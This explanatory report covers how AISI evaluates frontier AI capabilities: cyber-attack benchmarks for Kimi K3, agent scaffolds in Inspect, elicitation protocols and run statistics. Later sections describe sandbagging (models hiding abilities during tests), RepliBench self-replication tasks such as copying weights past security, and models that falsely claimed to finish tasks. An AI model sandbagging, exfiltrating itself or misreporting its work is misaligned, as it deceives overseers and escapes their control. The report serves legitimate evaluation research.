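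One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent is told about the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, scoring higher the further it gets. The other was The Last Ones, again with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
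|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports the US figure for ExploitBench and notes that it is an average across unnamed models. In 2024 the institutes listed the exact version of every reference model. Without the names, readers can't work out how old the models are or repeat the comparison.

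Comparing K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, shows what releasing K3's weights would add to what anyone could already download. Comparing it with the US models shows how far it was from the frontier. On ExploitBench, the difference was largest at the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and K3 in none.

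K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had managed six and seven out of ten. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) dates the first success by any model to April, with Mythos Preview, so K3 matched it only about three months later. But K3 was far less reliable, and a measure based on reliability would give a longer delay. The average number of steps is also hard to interpret. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that the steps are not equal amounts of work, so step 17 of 32 isn't necessarily halfway.

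The token limit also affected the comparison. In AISI's tests on its ranges, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens. A larger budget might therefore have helped the leading models, K3, or both, so the gap could have widened or narrowed.

The institutes turned off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compares ability fairly, but it understates how useful K3 is to an ordinary attacker relative to the US models, whose public versions would refuse such requests.

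The institutes also placed K3 on a common scale of hacking ability, using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together. This lets them compare models that took different tests. A gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with a 50% chance would rise to about 91%. K3's position rested on ExploitBench alone, so it would be wrong if K3 were unusually good or bad at attacking browsers. The institutes gave K3 a wider margin of error than the other models.

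A separate test by the security company Irregular supports the general finding. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's set of long hacking scenarios. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved some of them a few months after closed models first did, but that the best closed models remained clearly ahead on the hardest work.

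As more models completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. On one of them, Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Without Sol's failures, it would have been hard to tell whether the newer models got perfect scores because they were more capable or because the range was easy.

In December, AISI updated its estimate of how far open models lag behind. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag is about four months to the model's release and five to the publication of its weights. The November date matters more for safeguards, because Moonshot could monitor and block users until the weights were public.

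## The default agent in Inspect and the gains from better agents

AISI runs its agent tests in Inspect, which other evaluators also use. Inspect comes with a ready-made agent, whose settings can affect the scores evaluators record even if they never thought about those settings.

### How Inspect runs a test

In Inspect, an evaluator defines a test as a task, which consists of a dataset of problems, a solver that works on each problem and a scorer that grades the result. The solver can range from a single model call to a full agent. An agent also needs tools, a sandbox and limits. In AISI's capture-the-flag example, the solver is an agent with a shell and a to-do list, and the scorer checks whether the submission contains the flag.

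The evaluator can swap one part and keep the rest, for example by running the same challenges with two different agents. If the evaluator doesn't name a solver, Inspect uses the default AISI chose, which is a single call to the model with no agent. The model would then have to guess the flag without opening a file.

### What the default agent does

AISI's standard agent, react(), is its version of the ReAct loop. AISI recommends it as the baseline for judging more complex agents, and warns that it can be surprisingly hard to build a better one for a varied set of tasks. An evaluator who changes nothing gets this behaviour:

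- A short system prompt tells the model to reason before it acts and to submit its answer at the end. It contains nothing specific to hacking or coding and doesn't ask the model to check its work.
- The only tool is the one for submitting an answer, so the evaluator has to add a shell, a Python interpreter or whatever else the task needs.
- The agent gets one submission. If the evaluator allows more, the agent also gets oracle feedback on each wrong answer.
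- If the model replies without calling a tool, Inspect sends a message telling it to continue or submit. Some models announce a tool call and then forget to make it, and a simpler loop would end the run there.
- When a content filter blocks the model's reply, Inspect does not retry the request.
- When the conversation fills the context window, the run ends.

The last setting can leave much of a large token budget unspent. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the context window holds 200,000, so the run ends after 200 steps. The model will have processed about 20 million tokens, counting repeated ones, and 80 million of a 100 million token budget would remain. To use the rest, the evaluator has to turn on context compaction or let Inspect drop old messages, which shortens the conversation by roughly 30% each time.

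The agent has no built-in limit on messages, tokens or time. In *Agent Basics*, AISI tells users of a similar agent to always set one, since a model stuck in a loop might otherwise never stop. A message limit may not work if Inspect is also set to drop old messages, because the conversation may never get long enough to reach it.

AISI found that react() can lose track of its work on long tasks, so it built a second agent, deepagent(). AISI's *Deep Agent* explains the design, and AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* lists the settings for both agents.

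| Default setting | react() | deepagent() |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1 | 1 |
| Retries after a refusal | none | 3 |
| When the context window fills up | run ends | compaction |
| Notes that survive compaction | no | yes |
| To-do list | no | yes |
| Subagents | none | for research, planning and general work |

Each subagent starts with an empty conversation and returns only a summary, which keeps the main agent's context short. Switching from react() to deepagent() changes five of these six settings at once, so a difference in scores would not show which of the five mattered.

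### Connecting other agents

Evaluators can also use agents that other people wrote. AISI's *Agent Bridge* explains that the outside agent runs as usual, but Inspect intercepts its requests and passes them to the model under test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* packages two popular coding agents this way, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. By May 2026 Meridian Labs had added others, including Google's Gemini CLI.

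A bridged agent may behave differently from the product customers use. By default, Inspect ignores the temperature, output length and reasoning effort that the agent requests, because its developers may have chosen them for a different model. For agents in a sandbox, Inspect also blocks web search unless the evaluator allows it, because the search would run outside the sandbox. Claude Code normally sends some background work to a smaller model, but Inspect redirects it to the model under test. These defaults are sensible for a controlled test, but an evaluator who wants to know what a customer could do with Claude Code has to change some of them.

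Two evaluators could both report using a "default ReAct agent" and have used quite different scaffolds. Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers* describes the default agent of Inspect Harbor, a package for running another family of tests in Inspect. Like Inspect's own default agent, it is a ReAct agent, but it comes with a shell, Python, a planning tool and compaction already enabled.

### An international test of agent settings

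*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint project of government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led tests of fraud and data leaks, and AISI led the hacking tests. The aim was to learn about testing methods, so the report identifies the models by letter instead of name.

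For the hacking tests, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, E and F, on Cybench and on 79 InterCode challenges. The teams used Inspect, with a version of Cybench and agents that CAISI had written. Each model had ten attempts per task, with a shell, Python and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
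| Prompt with more instructions to reason | InterCode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% for E and from 56.5% to 55.6% for F |
| Prompt with a worked example | InterCode score fell to 62.8% for E and 50.8% for F |
| No Python tool, or no shell tools | small declines, the largest for E without a shell |
| 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | almost no extra successes |
| Higher temperature | E's score fell, F's hardly changed |

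A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompts or from removing a tool. Only temperature mattered, and only for Model E. (The report's closing summary names Model F instead, apparently by mistake.)

The null result for tools is weakened because Python was still installed in the sandbox, so a model without the Python tool could start Python from the shell. On InterCode, this workaround multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. With a smaller token budget, models without the tool might have failed many more tasks. The teams also tried only two alternative prompts, and both models succeeded in only about 10% of Cybench attempts, so changing the prompt could not have lowered the score by much.

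The agents also had a tool for giving up, which may have mattered more, but the teams did not vary this feature. Model F gave up on about 40% of its failed runs. AISI's react() has no such tool and, if a model stops, prompts it to continue. Without the tool, Model F might have solved more tasks, or it might just have wasted tokens, as Model E did. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the budget hardly helped.

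Faults in the test environment probably lowered the models' scores more than the choice of prompt did. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode runs and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one challenge referred to a file as encrypt.txt when it was named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of this. In another challenge, the sandbox could not download a file that was available online, and all 20 attempts by the two models failed. The search was crude, and an agent can hit an error and then fail for some other reason. Still, Seah and colleagues concluded that the faults may have led them to underestimate the models, and they recommended checking that every task is solvable.

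The fraud and data-leak tests used a different, deliberately simple scaffold. They showed that a lack of ability can be mistaken for safety. Canada's institute found that in Farsi the models often began a harmful task but failed to run the tools needed to finish it. The institute expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

### How much better agents add

The joint exercise made small changes to one kind of agent, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured the larger effect of using a different scaffold. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, AISI compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct agent with the strongest model in the best externally built scaffold. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

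AISI does not say whether it means 40 percentage points or a 40% relative increase, but the relative increase is more likely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in late 2024, that range from 33.6% with the weakest scaffold to 53.6% with the best. A simple agent would have had to score below 14% for the gap to be 40 points.

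Either way, the gain was large. In AISI's data, a new model in a simple agent historically failed to match the best agent of the previous generation, so an evaluator who used only the simple agent would have been about a generation behind the most skilled users, at least in fixing software.

The gap seems to have shrunk since. The survey's scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that spread may come from mixing two models. mini-SWE-agent, which scored near the top, is deliberately minimal. AISI also saw signs of convergence, but could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy or scaffold builders had not yet adapted to the latest models.

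Some recent comparisons found no gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the developers' own coding agents let models complete longer tasks than METR's default scaffolds do. The defaults are a ReAct loop and Triframe, which consults an advisor subagent before every action. Claude Code did no better than the defaults with Claude Opus 4.5, nor did Codex with GPT-5. AISI likewise observed no difference between react(), deepagent() and Claude Code on Cybench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. AISI gives no scores, so it is hard to know how small a difference it could have detected.

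*AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's own agent software than with a general scaffold, whereas METR found no such advantage for the same model. The *AgencyBench* comparison covered only ten scenarios, and its general scaffold may have been weaker than METR's.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) provides little evidence about Inspect's default agent, react(), because it tested a different kind of ReAct agent. In the paper's version, the model writes its tool calls as ordinary text, whereas react() uses the model provider's own format for tool calls. The paper tried four agents on 15 customer-service tasks, and its ReAct agent did worst, or tied for worst, with all three models. GPT-4o solved 40% of the tasks with ReAct and 67% with the agent that suited it best, a difference of only four tasks. That better agent used the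 provider's format, as react() does.

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the same model's success rate varied by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Two scaffolds might therefore have very different success rates under a tight token budget, even if they perform equally well under a generous one.

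Scaffolds with similar average scores can also solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) ran five scaffolds with GPT-4o on 300 SWE-bench problems. All five solved only 52 of the problems, and the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one of the others solved. Some of this is surely luck, since five runs of one scaffold would not solve identical sets either. GPT-4o is also an old model, but scaffolds still change how newer models work on tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce the results of published research from its code. With Opus 4.5, the agent read images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent.

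### When everyone uses the same agent

Shared defaults make models easier to compare. If two evaluators use the same agent, tasks and limits, a difference in their scores probably comes from the models. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a controlled comparison of models needs a shared scaffold. AISI's 2026 study of test-time compute also used a single scaffold throughout.

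When evaluators share software, everyone who updates it gets the bug fixes. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October. One of them fixed a bug that counted the reasoning of OpenAI's models twice, which made compaction start too early. An evaluator with private software might have had a similar bug for years.

Until the repair, though, the fault could affect everyone who used compaction with those models. This illustrates the risk of homogenization. Evaluators who share an agent may all miss the same ability for the same reason, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. This argument is an inference from the findings on scaffolds, and no evaluator appears to have made it about Inspect or measured the effect.

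A set of tests is much more likely to catch a dangerous ability if the tests are independent. Suppose a model has such an ability and each test has a 30% chance of missing it. Five independent tests would all miss it 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). Five copies of the same test would all miss it 30% of the time, over 100 times as often.

Real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose a fault in the shared agent hides the ability from all five tests with probability 0.1, and that otherwise each test misses it independently with probability 0.22. Each test still misses about 30% of the time, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3. The probability that all five miss is now

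0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22^5 ≈ 0.10.

A sixth test with the same agent would leave this at about 10%, while one with an independent agent that also misses 30% of the time would cut it to about 3%. So once several evaluators have used the default agent, the next evaluator learns more by using a different agent, even if it is no better on average.

In the joint exercise, three institutions took part in running the hacking tests, but the wrong file name in the InterCode challenge would have misled an agent in any of their runs. If agents had failed in all three institutions' runs, that would have been poor evidence that the challenge was too hard for the model.

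The null results for recent models are the best reason not to worry much about evaluators all using a ReAct loop. If the loop does as well as Claude Code, they lose little by choosing it. But these results compare average scores, often on fairly short tasks, and AISI expects react() to do worse on long ones. The most worrying abilities, such as carrying out a whole cyber-attack, tend to need long runs.

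Another reply is that evaluators can override every default in react(). AISI's *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* requires tests in the Inspect Evals collection to let users replace the agent without editing the test's code. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells test authors to have a capable model attempt the task, to make sure the limits leave enough room to finish it. Both rules make it easier to avoid a bad default, but neither document records how often users do so.

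The available evidence on that is thin. METR's comparison shows that at least one evaluator checks its defaults against other agents, and the regular updates to Inspect SWE suggest that people use the bridged agents. But AISI acknowledges in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it does not always run scaffolding experiments tailored to a model and may therefore underestimate what models can do. The published scores in Inspect Evals probably involve even less tuning. AISI's *AGENTS.md*, which holds instructions for AI assistants working on the collection, recommends running each model on the full dataset or spending $5 on computing, whichever costs less. That is enough to check that a test works but leaves almost no money to try different agents.

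## The 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments

By mid-2025 AISI was running elicitation experiments on hacking, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. AISI considered methods in the field often inconsistent, and a technique that worked on one model or task often failed on another. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how researchers across the institute run these experiments. According to AISI's *Science of Evaluations*, the resulting protocol, a three-part checklist of good practice, was published on 16 July 2025.

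### What the checklist covers

The part on scientific rigour starts with a baseline, because an elicitation experiment measures a difference. The baseline could be the same model in a plain ReAct agent. Researchers also choose a type of analysis, such as a task-by-task comparison of two agents, before they see the results, so that they don't pick whichever calculation shows a gain. They then run a pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before it spoils an expensive test.

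The same part covers leakage and distribution shift. Leakage means information about the test tasks reaches the model, such as through a worked example in the prompt that reveals a flag. Distribution shift means the tuning tasks are a different kind from the test tasks. A prompt tuned on web-hacking challenges may not help with cryptography challenges, in which case the test would understate what tuning can achieve.

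Researchers share results inside the institute using common formats and shared documentation, and they report failures as well as successes. AISI does this to avoid duplicated work, but reporting failures also reduces bias, because a useless technique looks good if ten teams try it and only the one with a lucky result writes it up.

AISI calls the last part "elicitation craftsmanship". Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, give the agent suitable tools and try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). AISI's published summary doesn't define an egregious failure. METR (2024) had distinguished types of failure more clearly, telling evaluators to correct "spurious" failures even in the final test but to work on real ones only with development tasks. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft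 as evolving norms and has set up a working group on them.

The examples of elicitation that AISI gives all leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning and breaking safeguards, both on its 2024 list, are missing.

### An experiment that follows the checklist

Suppose a team wants to know whether a hacking agent does better when a second copy of the model criticises its plans.

1. The team takes a ReAct agent with a shell, Python and 2.5 million tokens per attempt as its baseline. The new agent gets the same tools and the same total budget, including the critic's tokens, so that a gain can't come from extra computing.
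2. It divides 80 challenges into 40 for development and 40 for the test, with a similar mix of types in each. It decides to compare the two agents' success rates task by task.
3. In a pilot on ten development tasks, the transcripts show that the critic's comments sometimes break the agent's tool calls. The team fixes this.
4. It tries several instructions for the critic on the development tasks, keeps the best one and makes no more changes.
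5. It runs each agent five times on every test task. The baseline solves 45% and the agent with a critic solves 55%.
6. It records the result in the shared format, along with the instructions that didn't help.

The uncertainty in the ten-point gain depends on how much the gain varies between tasks. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√40, or about 4.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. The critic probably helps, but the team can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot. They could have roughly predicted this uncertainty from the pilot. The team would need (30/2.5)² = 144 test tasks to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

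### The claim about training compute

AISI claims that elicitation can match the gains from five to twenty times more training compute. This claim probably comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which gives the same figures.

Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit for improvements on different benchmarks. If an enhancement improves the performance of a model trained with compute C, and matching that performance without the enhancement would take a larger amount of training compute, C′, then the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

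For example, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better on a set of maths problems with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion version did without it. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about 540/62 ≈ 9 times as much compute. The gain was therefore at least 9. Davidson and colleagues made many such comparisons, and the results varied widely:

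| Technique | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | PhysicalQA and CoQA (question answering) | about 2 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator | facts, maths and dates | over 20 |
| Toolformer | translation | no significant gain |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | HumanEval (programming) | over 10 |

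Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. AISI presents these two thresholds as the ends of a range, "between five and twenty times", but some gains were far outside it. For example, fine-tuning GPT-3 on human instructions and preferences gave a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers on models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-3.5 rather than running their own experiments. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. Their only figures for agents are for LATS, which also used about 80 times more computing per programming problem. They noted that the measure makes no sense for a task the bare model cannot do. It therefore cannot be used for much of what AISI tests with agents, since a model without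 tools cannot attack a network.

The evidence from later models is weaker. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in somewhat newer models, and many current models reason step by step without being asked, so this technique is now largely part of the baseline. Better scaffolds still helped a great deal on software tasks in late 2024, but METR found no gain from the developers' own agents in its comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These later scaffold comparisons don't convert their results into training compute, so they don't test the figure directly. The claim is a fair but loose description of what elicitation did for models up to 2023, and it is a poor guide to how much a test of a 2026 model might be missing.

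### Modelling different attackers

AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers could get out of a model, depending on their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford.

Knowledge of the subject matters because some techniques need a person to judge the output, such as by picking the best of ten answers from an agent. In a capture-the-flag task, anyone can easily check whether a flag is correct. In chemistry, a novice may be unable to tell a workable procedure from a plausible wrong one. If an expert picked the best answer in the test, the score would overstate what a novice could do with the agent.

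Suppose a model solves 15% of a set of tasks with a plain prompt, 35% with a public scaffold and 55% with a custom multi-agent system and a large budget. The 55% shows what a well-funded group could achieve with the model, but such a group might have managed the tasks without AI. The 15% could be more worrying if it applies to thousands of people who previously couldn't do any of the tasks.

These differences can shrink quickly, since a novice can download a scaffold as soon as an expert publishes one. Fine-tuning is also cheap. Davidson and colleagues put its computing cost at typically under 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes under 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 0.01% would be $5,000, plus labour. They suggested that developers allow for users' later improvements with a "safety buffer", introducing protective measures before a model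 reaches the capability level they consider hazardous.

### Forecasting later models

If heavy elicitation raises a model's score from 20% to 40%, its successor may reach 40% with an ordinary set-up. AISI therefore thinks elicitation experiments show promise as a cheap way to forecast capabilities.

A compute-equivalent gain could in principle be converted into a rough lead time. If developers quadrupled training compute every year and changed nothing else, a gain of 5 would put the elicited model about 1.2 years ahead (log 5 / log 4), and a gain of 20 would put it about 2.2 years ahead. Developers also improve their training methods, which would shorten both lead times.

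The simplest version of this forecast would have been too high for AISI's own results on software tasks, where new models in a simple agent historically failed to match the best agent of the previous generation. The forecast can also be too low when elicitation stops adding much. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's tests. A forecast based on that result would have predicted no further progress, but the models of 2026 went well beyond Opus 4.5. Elicitation experiments can only bring out abilities a model already has, and developers also add new ones through training.

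### How much effort is enough

AISI's summary of the protocol includes no minimum effort and no rule for when to stop. Its advice to exhaust prompt techniques is the closest it comes to a stopping rule, but a team can always try another prompt. Two teams could follow the checklist, one for two days and one for two months, and report quite different scores for the same model.

A simple rule would be to stop after, say, five techniques in a row had each added less than two points on the development tasks. The evaluator could then publish the score after each round so that readers could see whether it was still rising. AISI acknowledged three months later, in *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much more an agent could achieve with further engineering. In 2026 AISI released a tool called optstop, which ends a test when the estimates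 are precise or stable enough. This helps an evaluator decide how many runs to do, but not when to stop improving the agent, because even a bad agent's score can be measured very precisely.

The summary doesn't mention a duty to publish either. Researchers share negative results with colleagues, so an outsider who sees a low score can't tell how many techniques AISI tried. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. It also argued that many of these assumptions could not yet be well justified. AISI could meet a modest version of this standard by reporting the techniques it tried and the time it spent alongside each score.

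AISI hoped that its checklist would help build shared practices across the field. A year later, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies to which AISI belongs, published a best-practice document. For guidance on designing scaffolds, it refers readers to a US government document, METR's protocol and two research papers, but not to AISI's checklist. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", so developers can still decide how much elicitation to do.

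### When a model holds back

The checklist is designed for models that try to do well, but a model could conceal its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examines which elicitation methods recover the hidden performance. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two.

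In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models, so it relied mostly on prompts. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Many of these helped the honest models at least as much as the sandbagging ones. On InterCode, prompting raised one sandbagging model's score by 8 points, compared with the 13 points it was withholding. The team classified only one of the five models correctly.

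In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct solution to a task from the test in question recovered the full performance of one sandbagging model. The team ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagging model, but it also worked when the researchers tried it after the game. Training on a different test worked only in some cases, and training the models not to refuse requests didn't recover any performance.

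Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning also improved some honest models, one of them by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a large gain didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that identifying sandbagging still matters, because a model that does it may be deceptive in other ways.

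The successful method conflicts with the protocol's rules on leakage. The team trained on an example from the test and kept the version of the model that improved most on that test. This can raise scores too far. The model that was withholding 13 points on InterCode gained about 35 points. In a noughts-and-crosses test, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. An evaluator can use this kind of training to check for hidden ability, but should not report the result as an ordinary test score.

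Taylor and colleagues trained both sandbagging models from the same base model. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier or harder to unlock. The method would also be difficult to apply to AISI's longer agent tests. In the game, a stronger model wrote the correct solutions, but evaluators testing the most capable model usually have no stronger one. A human expert would have to write the solutions instead, which would take about 20 hours for a cyber range like The Last Ones. Outside evaluators often lack permission to train a model, and Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers do this training themselves.

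## Repeated attempts and the statistics of agent runs

An agent's results vary from run to run, so AISI usually runs each task ten times. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI calculated the success rate on each task and averaged these rates over all tasks. Inspect also averages repeated runs by default. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists alternatives, including pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) and a much stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

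### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts and see whether any of them worked. Each task then scores either 0 or 1, and a lot depends on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that Inspect now uses. The evaluator makes n runs of a task, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Then

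pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 2 of 10 runs. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these groups contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The evaluator repeats this for every task and takes the average.

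Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k as a shortcut gives a biased estimate. Here, using 20% for p gives only 67%. Pass@k rises steeply at low success rates and then flattens, so an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

The estimator needs many more runs than k to be stable. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists this as one of two assumptions behind the formula, along with independent attempts. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100. AISI usually makes ten runs, the minimum for pass@10. With n = k = 10, the formula gives 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the noisy method.

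The best settings also depend on k. For one coding model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for single attempts and then reports pass@10 may understate what the model can do.

### When the measure fits

Pass@k assumes that users can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, and unit tests to pick out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from repetition depended on having a reliable check.

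Pass@k can also reward guessing. On a question with four possible answers, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. This is hardly a problem for capture-the-flag tasks, since an agent is very unlikely to guess a flag that is a long random string, but it would be for a task that asks which of four servers is vulnerable.

A high pass@10 is also compatible with a very unreliable agent:

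| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 7% | 52% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, AISI's April 2025 test of self-replication, shows how much can depend on the choice of k. It divides the ability of an AI system to copy itself across the internet into four parts: obtaining its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to them. The benchmark has 65 tasks (a figure caption gives 86), grouped into 20 families. In one family, the agent has to sign up for a cloud account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to copy model weights to an outside server despite security measures of varying strength.

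Of the seven models AISI tested, the best had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants. No model passed the identity-check test, which requires the agent to produce a fake ID and a matching selfie.

The pass@10 scores don't establish AISI's conclusion that the latest models "can reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks". A model can score above 50% on a family of tasks by solving each task in only 7% of attempts, or by solving most of the tasks every time. "Reliably" would be fair in the second case, but pass@10 can't distinguish it from the first.

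The difference matters because replication takes several steps in a row. If there are five steps and the agent has a 7% chance at each, then with one attempt per step it would complete all five about once in 600,000 runs. With ten attempts per step and the ability to recognise success, its chance would be about 4%. Retrying is realistic for opening a cloud account but much less so for stealing weights, where a failed attempt could set off an alarm, so one value of k doesn't suit every task family.

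AISI designed the benchmark mainly to support claims of inability, on the reasoning that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own. Pass@10 suits that purpose because ten failures are better evidence of inability than one, though they are still limited evidence. An agent with a 1% success rate fails ten times in a row 90% of the time, and one with a 25% success rate does so in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts. In 300 attempts, the agent with the 1% rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

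Repeated attempts do not help if every run fails for the same reason. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished without doing anything. If a model does either on every run, its pass@10 will be zero whatever its ability.

The count of 15 families is uncertain because each family has, on average, only about three of the 65 tasks. If AISI made ten runs per task and the true pass@10 of each task was 50%, the score of a three-task family would have a standard error of about 29 points. Families near the 50% line could easily fall on the other side in a second test.

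The *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses average success rates instead. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These averages are much better evidence of reliability than the pass@10 results, at least for those 11 evaluations.

### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred data points

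Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each, always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Its score is 50%. If an evaluator treats the 100 runs as independent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. But the repeats only duplicate each task's first result, so the evaluator has just ten independent results, which give a standard error of about 17 points.

AISI ran four models on the 165 tasks of the GAIA benchmark, with ten repeats per task in each setting (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*). On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. When results are this consistent, an evaluator limited to 100 runs learns more about average performance from running 100 tasks once than from running ten tasks ten times. However, single runs give no direct estimate of pass@10 and can't show which tasks a model passes only some of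 the time.

Tasks within a family resemble each other too. An agent that can open one kind of cloud account can probably open another, so the second success adds less information than the first. If RepliBench's 65 tasks fell evenly into 20 families and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 31 unrelated tasks. The standard error would be about 46% larger than one calculated without accounting for the families.

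HiBayES is AISI's statistical framework and software for data like this. It uses hierarchical models, which jointly estimate the success rates of each task, each task family and the whole benchmark. The estimate for a task with few runs moves towards its family's average, which statisticians call partial pooling. For example, suppose a family averages 60% and its tasks are similar enough that this average counts as much as ten extra runs. A task with no successes in three runs then gets an estimate of (6 + 0)/(10 + 3), or 46%. With no successes in 30 runs, the estimate would be 6/40, or 15%.

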